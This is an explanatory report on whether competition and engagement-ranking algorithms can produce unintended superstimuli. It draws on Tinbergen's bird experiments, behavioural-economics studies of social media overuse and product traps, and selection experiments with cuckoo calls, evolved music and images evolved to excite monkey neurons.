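# Can competition and algorithms produce superstimuli that nobody intended?

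## What a superstimulus is and what is in dispute

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is a stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The term comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, and the idea comes from a few experiments on birds. Other writers have since applied it to junk food, television, video games and pornography. Some of them claim that competition between firms, and more recently software that ranks content by how much people use it, can produce superstimuli that nobody intended. Critics reply that people built these products, chose what to measure, and often knew what would happen.

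### Eggs and beaks

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that animals' unlearned behaviour never responds to a whole situation, only to a few features of it, which he called sign stimuli. A male stickleback guarding its territory attacks a crude dummy fish with a red belly far more fiercely than a realistic one without the red. The effects of separate features also add up, so one strong cue can make up for a poor imitation of everything else. Male grayling butterflies, for example, chase dark, fluttering shapes, and an experimenter can make a pale, gliding model more attractive to them equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter.

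An animal that relies on a few cues can be fooled by exaggerated versions of them. Tinbergen and his students gave birds plaster eggs of different sizes, colours and markings and watched which ones they chose to sit on. Most birds preferred dummies that were larger, more vividly coloured and more strongly marked than their own eggs. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples chose bright blue dummies with black polka dots, so big that the birds kept sliding off. Konrad Lorenz, Tinbergen's collaborator, found that a greylag goose would also make its egg-retrieving movement for a gigantic egg, according to Psych Web's *summary classic ethology*.

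The other famous case is the herring gull chick. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and recorded how the chicks reacted. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The strongest stimulus was a thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, though it hardly resembled a gull.

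Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistics on this effect. Ross-Smith (2009) tested it statistically in a closely related species, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Thirty-one chicks, hatched in an incubator and mostly about a day old, averaged 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 at a card model of an adult's head. The gap was much wider in a second experiment, at 20.9 against 10.4. In a third it was 22.0 against 20.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the other models in the third experiment had three of the rod's four features, and Ross-Smith suspected that these attractive models had made the chicks peck more at everything, including the plain head. The effect looks real, but its size depends a good deal on what else the chick has seen.

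Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features separately. White stripes on an otherwise ordinary head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, while a longer or thinner bill alone had almost no effect. Pecking was highest at an intermediate thickness, rising from 13.3 at a diameter of 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 to 4.5 mm, then falling to 15.7 at 12 mm.

The rod may resemble a worm rather than an exaggerated beak. Chicks call when they peck at realistic heads but are nearly silent when they peck at rods, which two earlier researchers took as a sign that chicks treat the rod as food. Ross-Smith's chicks did prefer food items that were striped, red and thin, but she could not rule out that the preference for the rod is a useless by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

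Tinbergen's published accounts of the red spot differ from his original data. He left data sheets and cardboard models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and the biologist Carel ten Cate later compared the sheets with what Tinbergen had published, according to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a head with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Over the years his accounts departed further from the data, and they eventually described an experiment he had never run.

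ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed red too often, as Tinbergen had, red did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, it did, and the ranking of the rest stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed right about the chicks and misreported how he knew. The replication concerns the colour of the patch, so it neither supports nor undermines the striped rod. It did turn up something that matters for any comparison with products people use every day: the chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately as they saw more of it. A strong stimulus can wear out.

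### From gulls to candy bars

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied the idea to people in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argued that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah, and that modern objects exaggerate what those instincts respond to. Junk food overdoes the sugar, salt and fat that were once scarce, and television overdoes laughter, smiling faces and sudden action. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer called the book timely but complained that Barrett had not weighed the drawbacks of these things against their benefits, which are often large.

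Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, applied the idea to markets in a 2007 essay, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. He argued that a candy bar matches human taste buds better than any food that existed while they evolved. Taste was once a fairly good guide to whether food was healthy, but manufacturers now supply the taste without the health benefits. They have less incentive to make food healthy than to make it tasty, because customers can't taste healthfulness directly. Yudkowsky also discussed video game players who had died after playing for days. He thought competition would push companies to make games more addictive, even though they have a reason not to ruin customers who need jobs to pay for subscriptions. If a game that is 5% more addictive can take half of a rival's customers, each company has an incentive to go slightly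 further than its rivals.

All of this is extrapolation. Yudkowsky's 5% and 50% are illustrative and come from no data. The gull experiments tested one well-defined movement in very young chicks, with a natural object for comparison. None of these conditions holds for a 30-year-old choosing between a game and sleep. Unlike those who borrow his idea, Tinbergen restricted sign stimuli to unlearned behaviour, and he reported that experience can make an animal much harder to fool. A male cichlid fish raised alone would court a silvery ball, while males raised among their own kind courted only live females.

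Learning doesn't always protect against exaggerated stimuli, though, and can by itself create a preference for them. Psychologists have long known of an effect called peak shift, which Ross-Smith describes alongside the gull work. An animal trained to respond to one colour for a reward, and to ignore a neighbouring colour, will often respond most strongly to a third colour it has never seen. This third colour is further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one is. There is also some indirect evidence in humans. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and age, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the paintings. Artists evidently exaggerate these features, but the comparison doesn't show whether viewers respond more strongly as a result, and findings about faces may not apply to games. The analogy between gulls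 and people is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but each product needs its own evidence.

Definitions of "superstimulus" differ on whether it must be harmful. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, define superstimuli as modern inventions that satisfy evolved desires better than anything ancestral could and that also damage survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. Tinbergen's older concept does not include harm. It is more useful because it leaves open whether a given superstimulus is harmful. A very funny film, for example, may be a superstimulus and harm nobody. The harmful case needs a separate name, and this report uses "capture" to mean that features of a product cause a person to use it more than they would choose to on reflection.

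### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky wrote about sweets and subscription games, but people now apply the same reasoning most often to online services. Discussions of these services use three terms. *Engagement* is measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video in a queue. An *A/B test* is an experiment in which a firm gives random groups of users different versions of a product and keeps the version that scores better.

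Ideally, a firm would score its product on *user value*, meaning how good the product is for the person using it, by that person's own considered judgement. User value is hard to measure, so firms often use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Watch time is a common proxy.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. People respond to cues that only imperfectly track what is good for them.
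2. Products and pieces of content vary in how strongly they trigger those responses.
3. Variants that trigger stronger responses last longer and spread further.
4. Beyond some point, exaggerating a cue raises the response more cheaply than adding user value does.
5. Nothing in the process removes variants because they harm users.

Conclusion: superstimuli accumulate, though nobody aims at them.

Premises 2 and 3 together describe *selection*, a process in which variants' different properties cause some to survive or multiply more than others. The *selection criterion* is the quantity that determines which variants survive, such as revenue, watch time, or user ratings.

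The bird experiments support premise 1 for birds, and they show that objects vary in pull, as premise 2 requires. They also illustrate premise 4, since three rings of white paint cost almost nothing and bring a chick no food, yet greatly increase its pecking. But chicks pecked less at thicker rods, so exaggeration can stop working. The experiments don't test premises 3 and 5, because no process was selecting and copying the most effective rods.

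Much of the argument depends on premise 4. If it were false, and the cheapest way to make people use something more were always to make it better for them, selection on engagement would also be selection for user value, and there would be little to worry about. Premise 5 is the most sweeping of the five and the easiest to attack as it stands, because customers quit, reviewers complain, parents confiscate phones, and regulators occasionally act. The lost subscription fee that Yudkowsky considered is another such brake. Strictly, the argument requires only that these brakes be weaker than the push in premises 3 and 4, which is a question of degree and has to be settled market by market.

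### The rival view

In premise 3, variants "last" and "spread", much as genes do, and no people appear. On the rival view, this wording hides the explanation. A product manager chose watch time as the target. A designer added the streak counter, perhaps after reading about why slot machines hold people's attention. Somebody saw the test results and shipped the winning version. These are *design choices*, decisions by identifiable people about a product's features or its selection criterion, and different choices would have led to a different product. The rival view also holds that in many cases these people knew the effects on users, and some critics cite internal company documents to show it. *Intending* an effect means having it as one's aim or as a means to that aim, which is more than foreseeing it, but someone who foresees harm and goes ahead is hardly a bystander to market forces.

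Yudkowsky's own examples give this view some support. He described tastiness as "reverse-engineered" and wrote of the "tricks" in video games, such as unpredictable rewards and challenges pitched between too easy and impossible. He also described how make-up artists, photographers and retouchers turn an ordinary woman into a billboard face that no real woman can match. Competition may explain why it pays to hire a retoucher, but people do all of these things on purpose.

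Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions. The first is whether variation, a selection criterion and enough rounds would be enough to produce superstimuli, even if everyone involved were well-meaning or not paying attention. Theory, simulation and controlled experiments can address that. The second is whether selection produced a particular superstimulus, such as a given app or feed. That is a historical question, and the answer depends on who proposed what, what they knew, and what would have happened with different people in charge. Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second, because even if selection can produce compulsive games, the designers of a particular game may have made it compulsive on purpose.

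Birds provide an example of a designed superstimulus and a possible example of an undesigned one. Tinbergen and Perdeck made their striped rod deliberately. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and biologists often explain the foster parents' devotion by the chick's huge, colourful gape and intense begging calls, which stimulate them more than their own young do. Ross-Smith lists this as a natural superstimulus but notes that some researchers dispute it. If the usual account is right, the gape evolved by natural selection, without a designer. You can't tell whether a stimulus was designed from the response to it, whether the response is a foster parent's care for a cuckoo chick or a player's sixth hour at a game.

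## When a stimulus captures people beyond their interests

A player's sixth hour at a game might be time well spent or a lapse he later regrets, and the number of hours doesn't show which. The evidence so far for premise 1, that people respond to imperfect cues, comes mostly from birds. The most direct evidence in people comes from experiments on social media. These mostly measure whether people use a product more than they themselves would choose to, which is slightly different from premise 1.

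### What counts as capture

Capture requires that people use a product more than they would choose to on reflection, and that something in the product causes the overuse. Asking people in advance is a practical way to learn what they would choose without relying on an observer's opinion of how they should spend their time. Suppose someone decides on Sunday how long she wants to scroll on Wednesday, knowing how her Wednesdays usually go, and then scrolls for twice as long. The extra time may count as capture.

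Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, use a similar test to separate addictive features from engaging ones. An engaging feature entertains people and makes them want to allow themselves more of the product in future. An addictive feature keeps them using the product in the moment, though they would choose in advance not to have the feature. Both kinds increase the time people spend on the product, so usage figures alone can't distinguish them. Under this test, a feature isn't addictive if people spend many hours on it just because they enjoy it.

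Capture is also much milder than clinical addiction. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people struggle to control themselves and persist despite harm, but it has no such diagnosis for social media. Someone who loses 20 unwanted minutes a day to a feed is far from having a disorder, but the feed may still have captured those minutes. Economists use "addiction" to mean habit formation, where use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. Self-control problems are close to capture, but the economic definition leaves open whether the product causes them.

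A product can also capture people without any lapse of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, define a product market trap as a product that people feel pressured to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it did not exist.

A gripping novel that keeps a reader up until three in the morning is usually just a good novel. She would buy the sequel, and she would refuse if a friend offered to lock the book away at eleven every night. If she would gladly accept the offer, the novel has captured her a little.

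A slot machine can entertain some players and capture others beyond their interests. A tourist who brings $40, loses it and goes to dinner has bought some entertainment. But if a regular meant to leave at ten and is still playing at two, the machine's unpredictable payouts are a plausible cause. People can play slot machines alone, so social pressure doesn't complicate the case.

A short-video feed looks much like the slot machine to someone who means to watch for five minutes and watches for fifty, but the cause is harder to identify. The feed may have held him with exaggerated cues, or he may have been avoiding an essay, in which case a newspaper might have distracted him just as well.

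A teenager might join a network because her whole class is on it. Because her classmates arrange their weekends there, she may use it exactly as much as she would choose to on reflection. She is still trapped, and a screen-time limit wouldn't help her. In a paper for the 2026 World Happiness Report, summarised in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, researchers argue that teenagers can't easily quit alone because they fear losing their social connections. The same girl might also join for her classmates and then stay up until 1 a.m. because of the feed.

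### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having a reward, from wanting, the pull towards it. A cue can trigger wanting, which may conflict with what a person thinks is worth having. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and Berridge used such facial reactions to measure liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without showing more pleasure in it. Berridge and the psychologist Terry Robinson argued that addictive drugs make the wanting system more sensitive, so craving can grow while pleasure stays the same or fades.

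A superstimulus could therefore raise wanting without raising liking, because wanting responds to cues that a reward is near, and someone can exaggerate a cue, as Tinbergen did with his rod, without improving the reward. A red badge on a phone might signal a message from a friend but turn out to announce a sale. Any process that selects on clicks or minutes would then measure how much people wanted something and could miss whether they liked it.

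This is only a hypothesis about phones, though, because Berridge's experiments used rodents and sugar. Many superstimuli probably increase both wanting and liking, since sweets do taste good. A stimulus can also capture people who enjoy it. Someone may like every minute of a late-night game even though he hoped beforehand to go to bed on time and wishes the next morning that he had. Repetition could either weaken or strengthen a feed's pull, since gull chicks lost interest in the red model as they saw more of it, while drug craving can grow with use.

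### The objection from choice

Economists usually infer what people want from what they do. On this view, called revealed preference, someone who scrolls for two hours has shown that she prefers scrolling to everything else she could have done, and an outsider who calls some of it "excess" is substituting his own taste for hers. Survey answers are weak evidence on this view, because people can say they would like to scroll less without giving anything up.

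Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy extended this view to addiction in a 1988 model. Their consumer knows that using a product today will make her want it more tomorrow, and takes this into account when deciding whether to start. In the model, her habit is the best plan available to her given her tastes, even if it looks regrettable from outside. Economists can test the model's prediction that she will cut back now if she learns that the price will go up next year, because using less now will make her want less then.

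Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, built a model that contains Becker and Murphy's as a special case. Past use leaves a stock of habit *s*, which grows with current use *x* and fades over time:

*s*(next period) = ρ(*s* + *x*), where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1.

In the model, a person values a period's use, *x*, at *u* in advance, but when the time comes she chooses as though its value were *u* + γ*x*, where γ is the strength of temptation. She may also underestimate γ and choose as if her habit stock will stay at its current level. If she feels no temptation and fully accounts for how her habit will change, she is the rational addict.

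Temptation and habit compound each other, so a modest temptation can eventually produce a good deal of use. Let *b* be the rate at which extra minutes lose their value, and ζ the amount by which past use makes current use more attractive. For someone who ignores habit entirely, temptation at first adds γ/*b* to her use. Once the habit has built up, it adds γ/(*b* − ζρ/(1 − ρ)), which is larger because the denominator is smaller.

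A rational addict would not pay to restrict her own future choices, since her future self will want what she wants now. She also would not consistently overestimate or underestimate her future use. Allcott and colleagues tested these predictions in their experiment, along with the one about future prices.

### An experiment with limits and bonuses

About 2,000 American adults took part in the spring and summer of 2020. The researchers recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use, and had them install an Android app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

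A randomly chosen quarter of the participants learned that in three weeks they would start earning the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. During the three weeks of payment, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group (39% less). After the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes a day less for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three, which is what habit formation would produce.

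Separately, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Most of them either had to wait up to 20 minutes to override a limit or could not override it at all. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

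The rational addiction model's other predictions also fit poorly. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use, by about 6 minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded people of their recent totals. People who knew that the bonus was coming barely cut back beforehand. Their response was about 12% of what the model predicts for someone who fully attends to habit, and may have been zero. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they seem to have understood their habits without acting on that knowledge.

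Demand for commitment is better evidence than regret, because it is harder to dismiss people's willingness to give up money and access. More than half the participants said that they used their phones too much, but people also say they ought to exercise more. Earlier research had found that people sometimes accept commitment contracts because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept resetting and using the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who did so most also tended to report more signs of addiction. This is fairly convincing, though the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

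Participants could change any limit from the next day, but only about 4% of the group opted out for good. Most people still wanted a limit after several weeks of living with it, so their preference was more than a passing good intention. This is a reply to defenders of revealed preference, who can ask why people's judgement on Sunday should outrank their judgement on Wednesday, since on Sunday they may forget how tired they will be. It also supports a version of premise 1 in humans, that what people do in the moment departs fairly predictably from what they would choose for themselves.

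The most widely quoted result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment measured a reduction of 22 minutes, and the 48 comes from a model that adds the long-run effect of weaker habits. The model assumes, among other things, that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. It also assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. If they removed only part of it, the true figure is larger. Adjusting the sample to resemble the US population also raises the estimate. The 31% figure may therefore well be too low, at least for these apps in 2020.

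Individuals vary widely around the average. In their 2026 summary of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can also spend more time on a product than they want to and still be much better off having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users, and cite estimates that a single platform provides its American users with between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year.

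Those dollar values depend heavily on how the question is asked. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans and found that the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but would demand $99 to stop. People commonly want about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, so a ratio of about 20 to 1 is unusually large. Sunstein suggests that some people regard social media as a "wasting time good", which they choose to use but consider worthless on reflection. He also warns that many low answers may be protests at paying for something that has always been free. In either case, neither price reliably measures Facebook's value to its users.

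### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments test whether people feel better when they leave a platform. For the largest so far, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so the comparison shows the effect of five more weeks away. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

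People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. These effects are small compared with the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis, which improved emotional state by 0.27. The Instagram result also lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The effects looked larger for Facebook users over 35 and female Instagram users aged 18 to 24, but the researchers hadn't planned those comparisons in advance.

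In the experiment, people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The study therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. If those other apps also capture people, the small effect is no reason to worry less about any of them.

People who would be happier without an app also aren't necessarily captured by it. In an earlier experiment that Sunstein discusses, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook were happier and less anxious, yet the median participant still wanted about $86 to stay off for another four, down from $100 before the break. They may have anchored on their earlier answer, or hardly noticed such a small improvement in mood. But they may also have valued things that the happiness questions didn't cover. For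 example, they had come back knowing less about politics. Some people would accept a little more anxiety to keep up with the news or their friends, and those who judge that trade worthwhile aren't captured.

More data of the same kind are coming. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a planned 23-country experiment in which more than 8,000 participants are expected to cut their use for two weeks. Studies that let people choose whether to take a break are less useful. For example, *Social media detox and youth mental health* followed adults aged 18 to 24 through an optional week off, and those who opted in may already have differed from the rest.

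A typical trial takes one person off social media while her friends carry on posting, a problem that Felton (2026) raises and that a larger randomised sample would not fix. Critics of social media mostly worry about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined, which changed social life even for those who stayed off. Quitting alone might feel lonely even if everyone would be happier quitting together.

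### Products that users wish away

Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure that difference. They asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine whether they received a real offer.

Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. These amounts fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers said they would also ask the other participating students at the user's university to leave. The researchers then asked something the usual measures omit, which was how much users would value having all the participating students leave, including themselves. The average user was willing to pay $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off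 if the platform disappeared from their campus.

Using TikTok does reveal a preference here, but only for being on it while everyone else is. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, shows that this can happen among people with accurate expectations and perfect self-control. A similar pattern can occur without overuse. In the paper's survey about luxury brands, 44% of people who had bought such goods for themselves would prefer a world without them.

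The exact numbers are less certain than the general finding. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly whether they would prefer a world without it, only 33% said yes, against the 60% implied by the pricing exercise. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure than the pricing exercise, at 57%. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. College students may also not resemble schoolchildren or older adults. Still, if a general dislike of technology or something odd about the questions explained the finding, it would probably have affected answers about map apps too, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without those.

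Among users who wished a platform didn't exist but kept using it, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. If leaving would in fact mean missing party invitations, the fear is realistic and doesn't support premise 1. If notifications and visible lists of who is online make people overestimate what they are missing, the fear is a response to an exaggerated cue. The draft doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

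### Overuse without an exaggerated cue

None of these experiments varied the features of a product. Allcott and colleagues changed the price of using apps and the tools people had for resisting them, the deactivation studies removed whole platforms, and Bursztyn and colleagues asked about removing platforms from a campus. The experiments can therefore show overuse or a trap, but not what in the product caused it.

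Self-control problems are common even without an exaggerated stimulus. In the limits experiment, the activities participants most often said they did too much or too little of included exercise and saving for retirement, as well as social media. People put off opening a pension without any superstimulus to distract them. People might overuse a moderately pleasant pastime if it is always within reach, and the web browser, one of the six kinds of app in the study, is not an obvious superstimulus. Habit formation is also ambiguous evidence, since people who use an app more may have learned to get more out of it.

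An experiment could identify capture by randomly switching a feature such as autoplay on or off, then measuring how long people watched and how much they would pay for a limit on their viewing. If autoplay raised both, it would be increasing use that people wanted to restrict. If it raised only viewing time, people might simply like it. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction, which matters for both regulation and the lawsuits over addictive design.

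Even that would not establish a superstimulus without a comparison to the natural stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck could compare the rod with a model of a gull's head by counting pecks. An equivalent study of social media would test whether a column of likes draws a stronger response than praise from a friend in person.

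## How selection can shape a stimulus without a designer

Even if a study found that likes draw a stronger response than a friend's praise, it wouldn't show whether somebody designed the column of likes to have that effect or whether it was the strongest of many versions. Premises 2 and 3 describe the second possibility, in which stimuli differ in how strong a response they draw and the stronger ones spread.

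### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit their parents' advantages. These conditions aren't limited to living things. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that many markets meet them, since products differ, buyers let some product lines die out, and most new products are modified versions of older ones.

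Inheritance matters a great deal, though Premise 3 covers it only in the word "spread". Someone who picks the best of 1,000 songs gets a song that already existed. If she then picks the best of 1,000 slightly altered copies of the winner, and repeats this many times, she can end up with something far outside the range of the original songs. Tinbergen could build his striped rod in one step, but a process without a designer would normally have to reach such an extreme by accumulating small changes.

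Lewontin's conditions don't specify where the variants come from or who selects among them. They would still hold if a designer proposed every variant and a committee chose every winner. Showing that selection occurred is therefore not evidence that nobody designed the result.

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with human breeders, and distinguished two kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a pigeon with a bigger tail, and chooses parents accordingly. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. One of Darwin's examples was a man who breeds from his best pointers simply because he wants good dogs. Over generations, owners like him alter the breed. The claim about unintended superstimuli is mostly a claim about unconscious selection. The people involved have aims, such as a good dog or a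 product that sells this quarter, but they don't intend the long-run change.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a different distinction, between selection *of* things and selection *for* properties. He described a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for small size, because size determines which balls fall through. Here "for" refers to causes and implies no purpose. If the most popular videos in a feed are also the angriest, the feed has selected angry videos, but it may have selected for another property they tend to have, such as brevity.

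The social theorist Jon Elster objected to the way social scientists often explain a practice by its benefits. An example is "Feeds are compulsive because compulsive feeds are profitable." Elster required such explanations to identify a feedback loop through which the benefit keeps the practice going. For example, profitable firms might expand, or rivals might copy them. But if a manager sees the revenue and orders more of the same, the explanation is an ordinary intention. Elster's strict version of this kind of explanation therefore requires that the people who produce the effect don't intend it, and that those who benefit don't recognise where the benefit comes from.

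### A chick that sounds like a brood

The common cuckoo shows how selection can shape a stimulus without human involvement. Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick throws the host's eggs or young out of the nest. The host pair then raise only the cuckoo, which needs as much food as a whole brood. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, studied how a single chick gets that much from reed warblers. They found that size alone isn't enough. When they replaced the warblers' brood with one blackbird chick, the parents brought it one chick's share, according to Times Higher Education. When they also played recordings of a cuckoo's begging calls, the parents brought the blackbird enough for a whole brood.

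*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains how the cuckoo chick exploits the warblers' begging system. Parents respond both to the open mouths they see and to the calls they hear. The cuckoo has only one mouth to show and makes up for it by calling unusually fast. Its gape is therefore the weak part of its display, though popular accounts often stress it.

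Whether the call counts as a superstimulus depends on the comparison. It brings in far more food than a single warbler chick would get, but only about as much as the full brood that warbler parents normally feed, so it could be called a very good imitation of a brood. It still clearly exploits the parents, who spend weeks feeding a chick that has killed their own.

Chicks whose calls bring more food are more likely to survive and pass on whatever made them call that way. Biologists infer this history of selection from its result, though, and inheritance only partly explains the calls. Cuckoos raised by reed warblers beg differently from cuckoos raised by dunnocks. Madden and Davies (2006), in *A host-race difference in begging calls of nestling cuckoos Cuculus canorus*, moved chicks between the two hosts' nests and found that the difference develops through experience. Evolution seems to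 have produced a chick that adjusts its calls to the hosts that raise it.

A begging call that works on one host can fail on another. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo nestling calls at the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, a species cuckoos rarely use as hosts. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but males brought less than they did with no recording or with recordings of swallow chicks. Females also brought less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by warblers. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which may explain some of the difference between the responses to them, but can't easily explain why males brought less food than they did with no recording.

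### Music from listeners' ratings

In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) could follow every generation of their experiment, which nobody did for the cuckoo's call. Their program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of computer-generated sound, which visitors to a website rated from one to five. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program dropped the bottom ten and paired the top ten at random. The pairs produced 20 new loops, which combined features of both parents with some random mutations.

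The experiment ran for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners. Inside Science counted 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops. That is fewer than two ratings per loop on average, so one listener's dislike could wipe out a promising line. Selection worked despite this noise. Volunteers who rated loops from the whole history preferred later ones, which had more of the chords found in Western music and more complex rhythms. No listener had composed anything or could have known what the loops would sound like 500 generations later.

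The researchers already knew that the program could make fairly good music when a single user made all the choices. According to *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), a press release from Imperial College London, they wanted to know whether it could also do so with hundreds of listeners choosing. One user with a sound in mind would be close to Darwin's methodical breeder, while the public version was unconscious selection or very close to it.

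The improvement stopped after 500 or 600 generations. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* gave two likely reasons. Mixing two good loops may have separated features that worked well only together, and random mutations may have spoiled the better loops more easily. Listeners could still choose the best loops, but those loops no longer reliably produced good offspring. An undesigned process can therefore stall well short of the strongest possible stimulus, even if nobody tries to restrain it.

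DarwinTunes is good evidence that premises 2 and 3 can work together without a composer, but it doesn't support the claim that the results will be bad for people. The researchers selected loops by how much people liked them, which for an eight-second loop is probably close to user value. They might have got quite different music if they had selected loops by how often people failed to switch them off.

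Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that the experiment exaggerated the role of selection. The program changed loops at random, while people who pass on a song or a story change it towards what they find pleasing or easy to remember. In earlier experiments by Kirby and others, people learned an artificial language, then the next participants learned it from their output, and so on. Nobody selected the better languages, but after several rounds the languages had acquired basic properties of real ones, because each learner's small errors changed the language in the same direction.

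If these critics are right about culture generally, a stimulus can become exaggerated without a designer or selection. Portrait painters may have enlarged their sitters' eyes in this way, each copying slightly exaggerated examples and adding a little more. The five-premise argument would then understate how easily unintended superstimuli can arise. It would also be wrong about the cause in some cases, and in those cases removing the competition would not remove the exaggeration.

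### Pictures evolved on a neuron's firing

In the experiment closest to Tinbergen's, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from single neurons in a part of the monkey visual cortex that responds to complex shapes such as faces (*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*). They generated pictures with a neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. The first 40 pictures were grey random textures. A monkey looked at each for a tenth of a second while the researchers measured how strongly the neuron fired. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures drew the strongest response unchanged, made 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the old ones, and repeated the process for up to 250 generations, in sessions of one to three hours.

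In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the neurons' response to the evolved pictures changed significantly over the session, almost always rising. Each animal's average gain was between 25 and 84 spikes a second. Responses to ordinary reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons weren't simply becoming more excitable.

Ponce and colleagues also compared the strongest response to any evolved picture with the strongest response to any natural one. The evolved picture drew a significantly stronger response in 24 of 46 experiments. The natural picture did so in one, at a site that responded slightly more to photographs of one of the monkeys' caretakers in a mask and gown. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference. The researchers had first tried the method on an artificial neural network, where most of the evolved pictures activated their target units more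 than any of 1.4 million photographs did.

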